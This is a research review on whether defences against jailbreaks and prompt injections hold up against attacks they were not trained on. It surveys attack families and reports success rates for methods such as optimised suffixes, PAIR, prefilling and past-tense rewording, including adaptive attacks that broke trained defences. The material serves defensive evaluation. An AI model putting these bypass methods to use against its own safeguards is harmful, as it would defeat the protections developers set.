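# Do AI defences trained on known attacks hold against attacks invented later?

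## Attack families, defences and what counts as unseen

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, for example for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around these refusals, and users keep finding new ones. Developers defend against jailbreaks largely by collecting known examples and training the model, or a separate filter in front of it, to resist them. It is hard to establish how much of this protection carries over to new jailbreaks, partly because researchers mean at least six different things when they call an attack "unseen".

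### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and their families

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define a jailbreak as turning a harmful request that the model would refuse into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the model's answer to the new prompt fulfils the original request. A jailbreak therefore has two parts, the thing asked for and the method of asking. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium, call these the hazard and the attack, and note that the same attack can be used with every kind of hazard. A defence can learn to recognise either part, and which one it learns matters a great deal for whether it holds against new attacks.

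A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model processes, meant to divert it from its user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that in a jailbreak the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, for example to steal private data or delete files. The hidden instruction may look harmless, since deleting a file is an ordinary request.

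An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method. The main ones are:

- Role-play: the prompt gives the model a character or a story in which a refusal would be out of place.
- Persuasion: the prompt presents the request as legitimate, for instance as research.
- Optimised suffixes: a program searches for a string of text that makes the model likelier to comply when it follows the request.
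- Model-written attacks: a second language model drafts the prompt, and often revises it in the light of the target's replies.
- Translation and encoding: the request arrives in a less common language or in a cipher.
- Perturbation: small changes of spacing or word order leave the meaning clear to a person but alter how the model reads the text.
- Decomposition and structure: the prompt splits the request into pieces or embeds it in code.
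- Multi-turn attacks: the attacker approaches the request gradually, over several messages.
- Indirect injection: the instruction sits in an email, a document or a tool's output that the model reads while doing something else.
- Extraction: the prompt tries to make the model reveal hidden text, such as the operator's instructions.

The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of choice. Xu and colleagues count seven types of jailbreak. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, also count seven families, covering 50 strategies, but the two sets differ. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sort attacks by mechanism and warn that widely publicised styles dominate test collections, which encourages overfitting to familiar patterns. Tehabsim,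 Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, test detectors on twelve "families", but three of these are a single persuasion method run with three different language models. Anyone who left one of those three out of training but kept the other two could report success on a new family, though the result would show little about how the detector handles unfamiliar attacks.

### Where a defence acts

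Some defences change the model's training. In adversarial training, developers show the model attacks paired with the responses they want, and adjust its weights until it gives those responses. Other defences act on internal representations, the numbers (activations) a model computes while it processes text. Circuit breakers, for example, disrupt the representations that lead to harmful output. A third group screens inputs, using a classifier to check each prompt or document before the model processes it and block any it classifies as an attack.

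The defence categories also overlap. Developers add circuit breakers through further training, so Xu and colleagues classify them as fine-tuning. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, uses the model's internals but classifies the input, as a filter does. Xu and colleagues also list safety instructions in the system prompt and filters on finished answers.

All three groups rely on generalisation from known attacks to unknown ones. Nasr and colleagues describe the premise of training-based defences as the idea that a diverse enough set of known attacks will teach the model to resist unknown ones. Input classifiers rest on the same assumption. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that it holds for classifiers fitted to curated attacks, because the range of possible jailbreaks is open-ended and changes quickly. They add that wider coverage can make a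 classifier more likely to block harmless requests.

### What the numbers measure

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is often another language model, and the rate means little unless readers know which judge was used and what it counts as a success. Maple and colleagues, the MLCommons benchmark's team, could not always reproduce published success rates. They say this is partly because some studies count any answer that is not a refusal, others count any serious attempt to respond, and others count only answers that achieve the harmful aim. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six common judges on the same human-labelled data and ranks the HarmBench test suite's judge among the better performers. However, when Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that the HarmBench judge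 had marked as successes, they found only three with harmful content that a person could act on.

Success rates also don't measure how severe each jailbreak is. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, notes that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of dangerous output, and that there is no agreed scale of severity. People can also disagree about whether a model was jailbroken at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

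An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often models answer the same requests unsafely without the attack. Across the eight open models in the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues measured unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and 18.65% of the same requests in jailbreak form. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for. That habit would not help against a jailbreak that looked unfamiliar.

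Researchers evaluate detectors with other measures. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

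Suppose a detector scores 20 harmless prompts and ten attacks. Eighteen of the harmless prompts score below 0.5, one scores 0.90 and one 0.95. All ten attacks score 0.80. Each attack outranks 18 of the 20 harmless prompts, so the AUC is high, at 0.90. But if the operator allows a false positive rate of 5%, or one harmless prompt in 20, the threshold must be between 0.90 and 0.95, and the detector misses every attack, a false negative rate of 100%. A threshold of 0.70 would catch all ten attacks but raise the false positive rate to 10%.

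A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector on Meta's Llama-2 model against one suffix attack and found an AUC of 0.942. The detector caught 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and caught all the attacks at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. If a study reports only AUC for unseen attacks, its detector may therefore stop almost none of them in use.

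### Six grades of "unseen"

| Grade | What the defence has already met | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|
| New request | The same template, carrying other requests | A different harmful request |
| New template | Other templates from the same family | A different wording or script |
| New family | Attacks from other families | A method absent from training |
| New dataset | Attacks and harmless text from other collections | A collection with its own sources, topics and format |
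| Later attack | Anything known when developers built the defence | An attack that did not exist then |
| Adaptive attack | Possibly the attacker's whole method | A version made to get past this defence |

The grades do not form a single ranking, because a new dataset may contain only old templates and an adaptive attacker may use a well-known method.

Detectors can score very well on attack families left out of their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a detector for extraction attacks and tests it by leaving each of four attack families out of training in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from the absent family with no false alarms. However, all four families are designed to extract the operator's hidden instructions, and a detector may do well by recognising that shared aim. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis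 of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) applies the same kind of test to jailbreak types and finds that the classifier is more likely to miss a type the more distinct its strategy is. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), "unseen" attacks are published jailbreak methods built from different building blocks than those used in training. Such an attack may count as a new template or a new family, depending on how different one considers the blocks to be.

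"Held out" is just as imprecise. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) splits the same jailbreak data in two ways. The first split mixes examples from nine sources at random, so every source appears in both the training and test sets. The second trains on four sources and tests on the other five. Both test sets contain examples that are new to the classifier, but only the second contains new sources. The difference can be large. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured an AUC of 0.997 for a probe on new examples from familiar datasets and 0.912 on datasets it was not trained on. Fomin adds that even the harder test does not measure how the probe performs against attackers who adapt.

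An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence it is trying to beat. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96% with an automated search that revised its attacks against the defended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also tests Meta SecAlign, in a different set-up, and reports adaptive success rates of at most 50% for it and other strong defences. Adaptive attacks therefore vary widely in strength, depending on how capable the attacker is and how long the attacker tries, and a failed one is weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against injections, reports an adaptive attack whose search never found a promising start. It does not count this as robustness and limits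 its claims to fixed attacks.

### One detector at several grades

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduces MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of a stored bank of harmless and plainly harmful prompts. MTK flags prompts whose pattern departs from the harmless one. The paper stipulates that the defender has no real jailbreaks to learn from and does not know the type of attack, so in that sense every jailbreak is new to MTK.

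Tehabsim and colleagues retested the detector on four open models, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. On Llama-3-8B, it detected some unseen attack families but failed on one. It caught 95.6% of the attacks that evolve jailbreak templates and 95.2% of one kind of optimised suffix, but only 0.2% of another suffix attack.

Nearly all the published examples of the missed attack carried the same harmful request, so the team built 850 prompts using the same construction, each with a different request. MTK caught 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it. The misses therefore came from the suffix rather than from the new requests.

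Next the team replaced 200 of the stored harmful prompts with examples built like the missed attack, none of which appeared in the test. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 100% as perfect detection of unseen prompts, even though the attack method was now known. On Mistral-7B, the same replacement lowered detection of the suffix attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

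A new dataset can also raise the false alarm rate on harmless prompts. With a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on curated instructions, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

None of this tests defences against attacks invented after them. Xu and colleagues date several of the methods in the retest to 2023 and 2024, well before MTK appeared in 2026. The detector had not been exposed to these attacks, but its designers could read about them and evaluate their design against them. The designers also tested an adaptive version of one suffix attack, while Tehabsim and colleagues assumed an attacker who submits published prompts unchanged.

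### Why held-out attacks may mislead

Developers cannot test a defence on attacks that do not exist yet, so they have to use held-out attacks, which already exist but were not used in training. Even the MLCommons benchmark uses only known classes of jailbreak.

There is a reasonable case for the substitution. Yin and colleagues point out that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and change only how the prompt expresses it. A defence that has learned to recognise the goal should therefore also work when the goal is expressed in new ways. The results for *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales components inside the model, are consistent with this. It rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, and 96.58% when its training also included two jailbreak families. Many real attackers also reuse existing attacks. *Breaking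 the Assumptions* (2026) tests defences only on prompts already in public circulation, on the ground that any defence should be able to stop those.

Held-out attacks are set aside without regard to the defence, whereas later attackers can try many ideas against it and keep the ones that work. The average over a held-out set therefore measures how the defence does against attacks that were not selected to beat it, while an attacker needs only one that succeeds. Nasr and colleagues go further and argue that real attacks will inevitably fall outside whatever collection the developers trained on. If they are right, a low success rate on held-out attacks could be accurate for those attacks and still be a poor forecast for later ones. How poor depends on whether the defence has learned to recognise something that new attacks cannot easily do without, such as the harmful goal itself, or only the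 surface features of old attacks.

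## What theory and image recognition say about unforeseen attacks

Researchers in image recognition studied unforeseen attacks for years before jailbreaks became a concern. An image classifier labels a picture, for example as "dog". An attacker alters the picture slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer but a person still sees a dog. Images suit this research because researchers can state exactly which alterations an attacker may make, such as changing each pixel by at most eight brightness levels. They can then train a classifier on one set of alterations, test it on another, and prove results about the difference. The basic results date from 2019 to 2023, and work from 2025 and 2026 has extended them, mainly to defenders who face several attack types or a succession of new ones.

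### The formal problem

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines a threat model as a rule that gives, for each input x, the set of inputs an attacker may replace it with, always including x itself. The defender trains against a source threat model, S. The attacker uses a target threat model, T, which allows everything S allows and more.

The risk under a threat model is the classifier's average loss, a measure of error, when the attacker picks the worst permitted replacement for every input. Write R(S) and R(T) for the risks over all the data the classifier could meet, and R̂(S) for the risk on the training examples. The defender can measure only R̂(S). The generalization gap is the difference between the risk the defender will face and the risk the defender measured:

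R(T) − R̂(S) = [R(T) − R(S)] + [R(S) − R̂(S)]

The second bracket is the usual problem of learning from a limited sample, where the attacks are known but the pictures are new. The first bracket would remain even with unlimited data, because the attacker has options that the defender never trained against. For jailbreaks, a new attack family belongs in the first bracket, while a new request in an old template belongs in the second.

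To bound the first bracket, the paper splits the classifier in two. A feature extractor, h, turns the input into a list of numbers, and a top classifier turns those numbers into scores for each class. The variation of h is the largest distance between the features of any two inputs that the attacker could substitute for the same x, averaged over inputs:

V(T) = average over x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, for x₁ and x₂ in T(x)

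The bound is then:

R(T) − R(S) ≤ ρ × σ × V(T)

Here σ limits how fast the scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. T(x) contains both the original input and the worst input under T, so on average their features differ by at most V(T) and their losses by at most ρ × σ × V(T). S(x) also contains the original input, so the worst loss under S is at least the loss on the original. On average, the worst loss under T can therefore exceed the worst loss under S by at most ρ × σ × V(T).

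The defender cannot compute V(T) without knowing T, so the paper bounds it using an expansion function, an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 and s(V(S)) ≥ V(T) for every feature extractor the defender might end up with. If such a function exists, reducing the variation under known attacks also lowers an upper bound on the variation under unknown ones.

An expansion function does not always exist. If S permits no alterations, V(S) is zero for every extractor, while V(T) can be large. The paper proves that one exists for linear extractors whose strongest and weakest responses do not differ too much, when both threat models limit the size of alterations, as measured by a standard mathematical norm.

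### A linear example

Suppose a classifier takes four numbers, gives each a weight of 1, and answers "A" when their sum is positive. If the numbers in one example add up to 0.5, its margin of safety is 0.5, which is how much an attack must lower the sum to change the answer.

Under the source threat model, the attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1. The score can shift by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so it stays at 0.1 or above and the answer doesn't change. Under the target threat model, the attacker may make any change of Euclidean length up to 0.5. This includes every source change, since changing all four coordinates by 0.1 gives a length of only 0.2. It also includes changing each coordinate by 0.25, which has length 0.5 and can shift the score by 1.0, to −0.5, flipping the answer. In a test limited to the source threat model, the classifier would have appeared robust on this input.

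The score can serve as the feature. It ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 under the source model, a variation of 0.8, and from −0.5 to 1.5 under the target model, a variation of 2.0. For these two threat models, the target variation of a linear classifier with four weights is at most five times its source variation, so s(v) = 5v is an expansion function. The classifier still fails because an expansion function limits how much the variation can grow but doesn't guarantee correct classification.

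The bound is also loose. If the loss is 1 minus the score (or zero for scores above 1), then ρ and σ are both 1. The worst loss is 0.9 under the source model and 1.5 under the target model, a gap of 0.6, but the bound allows a gap of up to 2.0.

Halving all the weights would halve the variation, but it would also halve the margin, so the same attack would still succeed. Low variation therefore helps a defender only if the classifier keeps its margin.

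### Penalising variation during training

The training method that follows from the bound, variation regularization, does this by adding a penalty to ordinary adversarial training. For each training input x, it minimises:

(worst loss over S(x)) + λ × (max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ over S(x))

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms use only the source threat model.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal compared classifiers trained with and without the penalty. In the results below, "per-pixel" training limits how much any one pixel can change, and "Euclidean" training limits the overall length of the change. None of the classifiers was trained on the pixel-shifting attack, which moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. The last column counts a picture as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack in the test: the source attack, larger per-pixel and Euclidean changes,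 pixel shifts and colour shifts.

| Dataset and training attack | Penalty | Unaltered pictures | Training attack | Pixel-shifting (with training attack) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
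| ImageNette, per-pixel | No | 80.56% | 49.63% | 34.27% | 25.68% |
| ImageNette, per-pixel | Yes | 78.01% | 50.80% | 42.37% | 31.82% |
| CIFAR-100, Euclidean | No | 60.92% | 36.01% | 1.80% | 0.40% |
| CIFAR-100, Euclidean | Yes | 51.53% | 38.26% | 5.12% | 3.11% |

The penalty improved protection against the unseen attack in every row without weakening protection against the known one, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by as much as ten points. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a program that always answered "dog" would be right 10% of the time under any attack. The penalised CIFAR-10 models did barely better than that in the last column.

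Accuracy against some held-out attacks fell slightly. For the CIFAR-10 model with per-pixel training, it fell from 24.94% to 24.38% under larger Euclidean changes. The trade-off was larger when the team added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, which limits alterations by an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. In one setting, accuracy against the worst of four attack types rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, but accuracy against per-pixel changes alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

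It is less clear whether the theory explains these gains. Target variation stayed below a fixed, fairly small multiple of source variation in tests on 315 saved versions of a standard network for each of two source attacks. But those tests covered only per-pixel and Euclidean limits, whereas the largest gain was against pixel-shifting. The paper also says that its bounds may predict unforeseen losses poorly, and that it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general.

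### Training on one attack type and testing on others

Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced the term "unforeseen attack" in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They trained 48 models on a 100-class set of photographs, with each model trained against one of eight attacks at a chosen strength. Their main score averages over six attacks, including simulated fog and snow, warping, and changes to the compressed form of the image. They meant these six to test defences built against changes measured per pixel or by Euclidean distance. A model scores 100 on an attack if it does as well as models trained against that attack.

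An undefended model scored 14.0. Per-pixel training, the usual defence at the time, reached 42.3 at best, and Euclidean training reached 50.7. So some protection carried over, even to attacks that look nothing like the training attack. But models trained directly on a given attack scored above 80 on it, and often above 90.

Training against stronger versions of the known attack eventually weakened the defence against held-out attacks. When the team raised the per-pixel limit in training from 4 to 16 brightness levels, the score against per-pixel attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the held-out score fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Someone who tested only the known attack would have seen steady progress. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues had similarly found that training against strong warping generally improved accuracy against strong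 warping but reduced it against all four other attack types.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the test in 2023 with eight core attacks and the full ImageNet collection of photographs. A standard network got 1.6% of attacked pictures right, compared with 10.0% after per-pixel training and 13.9% after Euclidean training. A newer and larger network with no adversarial training reached 19.2%, even though it got nothing right under the per-pixel attack. Better general-purpose features may therefore help more against unfamiliar attacks than training on a familiar one does, although the newer network also differed in size and design. On a 100-class subset, adding variation regularization to perceptual adversarial training raised accuracy on the held-out attacks from 26.2% to 29.5%.

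All of these scores are averages over attacks, which can hide a very poor worst case. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defences against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They scored each result relative to a model trained on that specific attack. The best defence averaged 67.76 out of 100, but the highest score any defence achieved on its own worst attack was 3.30. Extra training data and longer training both raised the average, but extra data left the worst-case score about the same and longer training lowered it.

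### Training against several attack types

Training on more kinds of attack barely helped when Kang and colleagues combined per-pixel and Euclidean attacks. Compared with training on Euclidean attacks alone, it took twice the computation and raised the score against held-out attacks from 50.7 to 50.9.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that a classifier sometimes cannot resist two types of attack at once. In their simplified task, each input has one strong clue to the right answer and many weak ones. A tiny change to every coordinate can reverse the combined evidence of the weak clues but not the strong clue, while a larger change to a single coordinate can reverse only the strong clue. A classifier must rely on one kind of evidence or the other, and its error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than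 always giving the same answer. The conflict was milder in their experiments on real images, where models built to resist several types of attack usually scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower than models specialised for one type.

One model in the same study looked much more robust than it was. It was trained on three types of change to handwritten digits and appeared to resist all three. But it had learned to hide its gradients, the signals that the training attacks used to find weak points. Its accuracy was 52% under attacks that don't use gradients.

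Recent methods have brought only gradual improvement. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each picture to a mixture of specialised networks and requires a correct answer under three types of size limit. It reaches 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.86% for the best earlier method in its comparison, and 39.65% against 37.52% on a 100-class ImageNet set. The model is trained for all three types, so these figures describe known attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten published robust models lose 12.3 points on average when the test covers several types of limit instead of the per-pixel one alone, and 23.5 points on the worst type. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which considers 21 attacks, finds that training on size-limited changes helps against most natural-looking corruptions, but training on most of those corruptions tends to weaken resistance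 to size-limited changes.

A deployed system is more likely to meet new attacks one at a time. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, model a defender who learns of attacks in sequence and has a short grace period to update after each. They allow weaker protection during that period, provided that the defender then recovers. Their theorem also drops the assumption that the new attack includes the old one. It bounds the difference in risk between any two attacks by the sum of how far each can move the model's outputs, plus a term for sampling error. The corresponding penalty trains the model to keep its outputs on an attacked picture close to its outputs on the unaltered one.

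In the first test, a CIFAR-10 model trained only on Euclidean changes got 69.7% right under that attack and 2.08% under pixel-shifting. A second model, trained the same way but with the penalty, got 48.23% right under pixel-shifting before any training on it. The team then updated both models on pixel-shifting only. Accuracy under the Euclidean attack fell from 69.7% to 45.45% without the penalty, and from 69.84% to 62.22% with it.

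After two more updates, each on the newest attack alone, the unpenalised model got 2.49% right under the worst of the four attacks, and the penalised model got 19.2%. A version that also kept training on old attacks reached 34.92%. Training from scratch on all four reached 37.44% but took 61 hours instead of 27. Continued training on old attacks therefore mattered at least as much as the penalty.

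Protection against unknown attacks remained weak in the worst case. In a wider test, the defender knew one attack and faced twelve. For a model trained on Euclidean changes, the penalty raised average accuracy from 44.25% to 48.92%, and accuracy under the worst attack on each picture from 0.10% to 5.94%. No other penalty in that comparison raised the worst-case figure above 8.36%.

### What carries over to text

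The definitions of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal require a set of permitted inputs but no measure of distance between those inputs. One could let S(x) be every known jailbreak version of a harmful request x, and T(x) every prompt that could obtain the same help. The generalization gap is then as well defined for language models as for image classifiers, but it is much harder to use for language models.

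Image researchers can search every change to a picture within a size limit for the most damaging one, and the limit is small enough that a person would still name the same object. Known jailbreaks are only a list, and finding the worst one reveals little about prompts that nobody has written yet. A small edit can also change what a prompt asks for, since a single "not" can reverse a request. For prompt injection, whether an instruction is an attack also depends on where it comes from. Image researchers at least have useful regions to start from, but the difference is partly one of degree, because the set of alterations that leave a picture's class unchanged is also infinite and Dai and colleagues could only sample it.

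The expansion function is missing. A jailbreak detector's features might ignore role-play wording completely. They would then not vary at all across role-play attacks, but a request in cipher could still change them drastically, so the detector's behaviour on role-play does not limit its behaviour on ciphers. Connecting the two would require evidence about the model itself, for example that it represents the harmful goal in the same way however the prompt expresses it. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a language model's activations instead of its prompts, does restore a distance, but the defender still does not know which future prompts would fall within it.

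Other theory avoids this problem by giving the defender access to the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) proves guarantees for defenders who cannot describe the set of attacks in advance but can query it in some way. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) stresses that the guarantees depend on the kind of access, such as an attack procedure that the defender can run against each candidate model. A company that employs skilled red-teamers to attack its own system has something like this access for attacks they can think of, but not for attacks that nobody has invented.

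The experimental patterns are easier to apply to language models, as things to check for. In the image studies, partial protection against unfamiliar attacks is common, worst-case protection is rare, and patching against one attack can undo protection against another. The last pattern has already appeared with jailbreaks, in the retest of the MTK detector on Mistral-7B.

The image results are hard to compare with the language-model results because the image attacker optimises each picture against the defended model, even though the type of attack is new to the defence. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their fog, snow and similar distortions barely affected classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident errors. A language model that withstands fixed held-out jailbreaks has therefore passed an easier test than the image classifiers faced, and tests by adaptive attackers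 are the closer comparison.

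## Adversarial training tested on attacks it did not see

Adversarial training came to language models from image recognition, where it was already in doubt whether a model that resists one attack will resist others. R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model, is the clearest early test because its developers trained it against only one attack. Its results date from 2024, and training methods have improved since, but an attack from November 2025 broke most of them.

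### The objective and the R2D2 training loop

Write θ for the model's weights, x for a harmful request and A(x) for the set of attacked versions of that request. Adversarial training looks for the weights that achieve:

minimum over θ of the average over x of [ maximum over a in A(x) of loss(θ, a) ]

The loss is high when the model is likely to comply. As with images, the inner maximum finds the worst attack and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. Training alternates between the two because changing the weights may change which attack is worst.

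For prompts, developers run a particular attack and treat its best result as the maximum. In effect, this limits A(x) to the prompts that the attack can find, so any protection against other prompts is a side effect of the training.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained R2D2 against GCG, a program that uses the model's gradients to search for an optimised suffix. GCG needs about 20 minutes on one GPU to attack a single request to a model of this size. The team therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them a little at a time. Each round of training has four steps:

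1. Draw eight prompts from the pool. Each comes with a target, a string that the attack tries to make the model produce.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each prompt to make its target more probable under the current weights.
3. Compute one loss that is high when the target is probable and another that is high when a fixed refusal is improbable.
4. Add the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful, and update the weights.

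Every 50 rounds, the program also resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The team ran 500 rounds, which took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Running GCG from scratch for all 4,000 draws would have taken about a week on the same hardware.

If p is the probability of the target and r the probability of the refusal, the two losses in step 3 are −log(1 − p) and −log(r). The first is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1, so training concentrates on the attack prompts that still work.

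### R2D2 against other attacks

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) later tested R2D2 against a range of attacks in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. R2D2 was trained only against GCG, so it had not seen any of the others in training. The table shows their results alongside those of Mazeika and colleagues. Each pair of figures gives the attack success rate on a comparison model without this training, then the rate on R2D2.

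| Attack | How it works | Mazeika and colleagues: Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | Zou and colleagues: Mistral 7B Instruct, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | Optimised suffix | 69.5%, 5.5% | 88.7%, 7.8% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | Fixed templates around the request | 66.0%, 13.6% | 77.4%, 14.2% |
| AutoDAN | Templates that a program evolves | 75.0%, 17.0% | 93.4%, 21.1% |
| Prefilling | The attacker supplies the start of the answer | Not tested | 95.0%, 46.9% |
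| PAIR | Another model writes and revises the prompt | 58.8%, 48.0% | 69.5%, 59.9% |
| TAP-Transfer | Another model writes the prompt against a different target | 69.3%, 54.3% | 85.8%, 68.7% |

Training cut GCG's success by more than 90% in both comparisons, but cut PAIR's and TAP-Transfer's by only about a fifth or less. The TAP-Transfer result is especially important because those prompts were not adapted to R2D2.

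The before-and-after comparisons are imperfect. R2D2 started from the Mistral 7B base model and had only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Zou and colleagues compared it with Mistral's own instruction-following model. Zephyr 7B is a closer match because it shares R2D2's base model and training code, but its developers also trained it on preferences between answers. But the difference between attacks does not depend on the comparison model, because PAIR succeeded almost eight times as often as GCG on R2D2 itself.

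Mazeika and colleagues observe that the gains were smallest against attacks unlike GCG, and suggest training on several diverse attacks. Similarity to GCG doesn't explain everything, though, since R2D2 resisted most hand-written templates, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes. Both templates and suffixes usually leave the harmful request intact and add text around it, while PAIR and TAP-Transfer can rewrite the request. R2D2 may therefore have learned to notice a plainly worded harmful request in odd surroundings, and it did refuse far more plain requests than Zephyr. But this explanation doesn't fit R2D2's resistance to requests in other languages (4.7% attack success) or to prompts that another model drafted without revising them (7.2%).

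Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2025) that rewording requests in the past tense also defeated R2D2. Attack success rose from 23% to 98% over 20 attempts per request, with GPT-4 as judge.

Even against GCG, the attack used in training, protection varied with the request. GCG never succeeded on HarmBench's short, self-contained requests, but it succeeded on 21% of those that came with a passage of background text. HarmBench describes the second kind as more realistic.

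### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid dependence on any one way of writing an attack. It splits the network at some layer into f, which turns the input into activations, and g, which turns the activations into an output. An optimiser then looks for the small change δ to the activations that does the most damage, and training adjusts the weights to withstand it:

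minimum over θ of the average over x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here y is the desired output and ε limits the size of the change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, reason that activations represent concepts more abstractly than words or pixels do, so changing them might trigger the same failure as an attack that nobody has written yet. Some of these changes correspond to no possible input, so some training effort may go to states that no attacker could produce.

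The team tested image classifiers on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection of unforeseen image attacks, leaving out two that resembled the training attack. They trained many versions of each model and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean pictures and on attacked ones. Latent training improved these trade-offs 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier facing attacks written by people, the advantage was only 1.1%. The team did not test jailbreaks.

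In the same paper, ordinary adversarial training against small pixel changes left most saved versions of an image classifier weaker against the held-out attacks than the model had been before that training. A few became stronger, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding that such training can help.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version of latent adversarial training to defend against jailbreaks. An optimiser changes the model's activations to make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The training data pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal, and contains no jailbreak prompts. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

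| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training without perturbations made the model more vulnerable to PAIR but less vulnerable to every other attack tested. Adding perturbations removed that weakness, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The last column combines changes to the activations with changes to the embeddings, the numbers into which the model first converts each piece of text, so its figures don't show how much the changes to the activations contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge marked as successful attacks were not, so the true success rates may be lower. When they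 attacked the model by hand, they still found prompts that worked.

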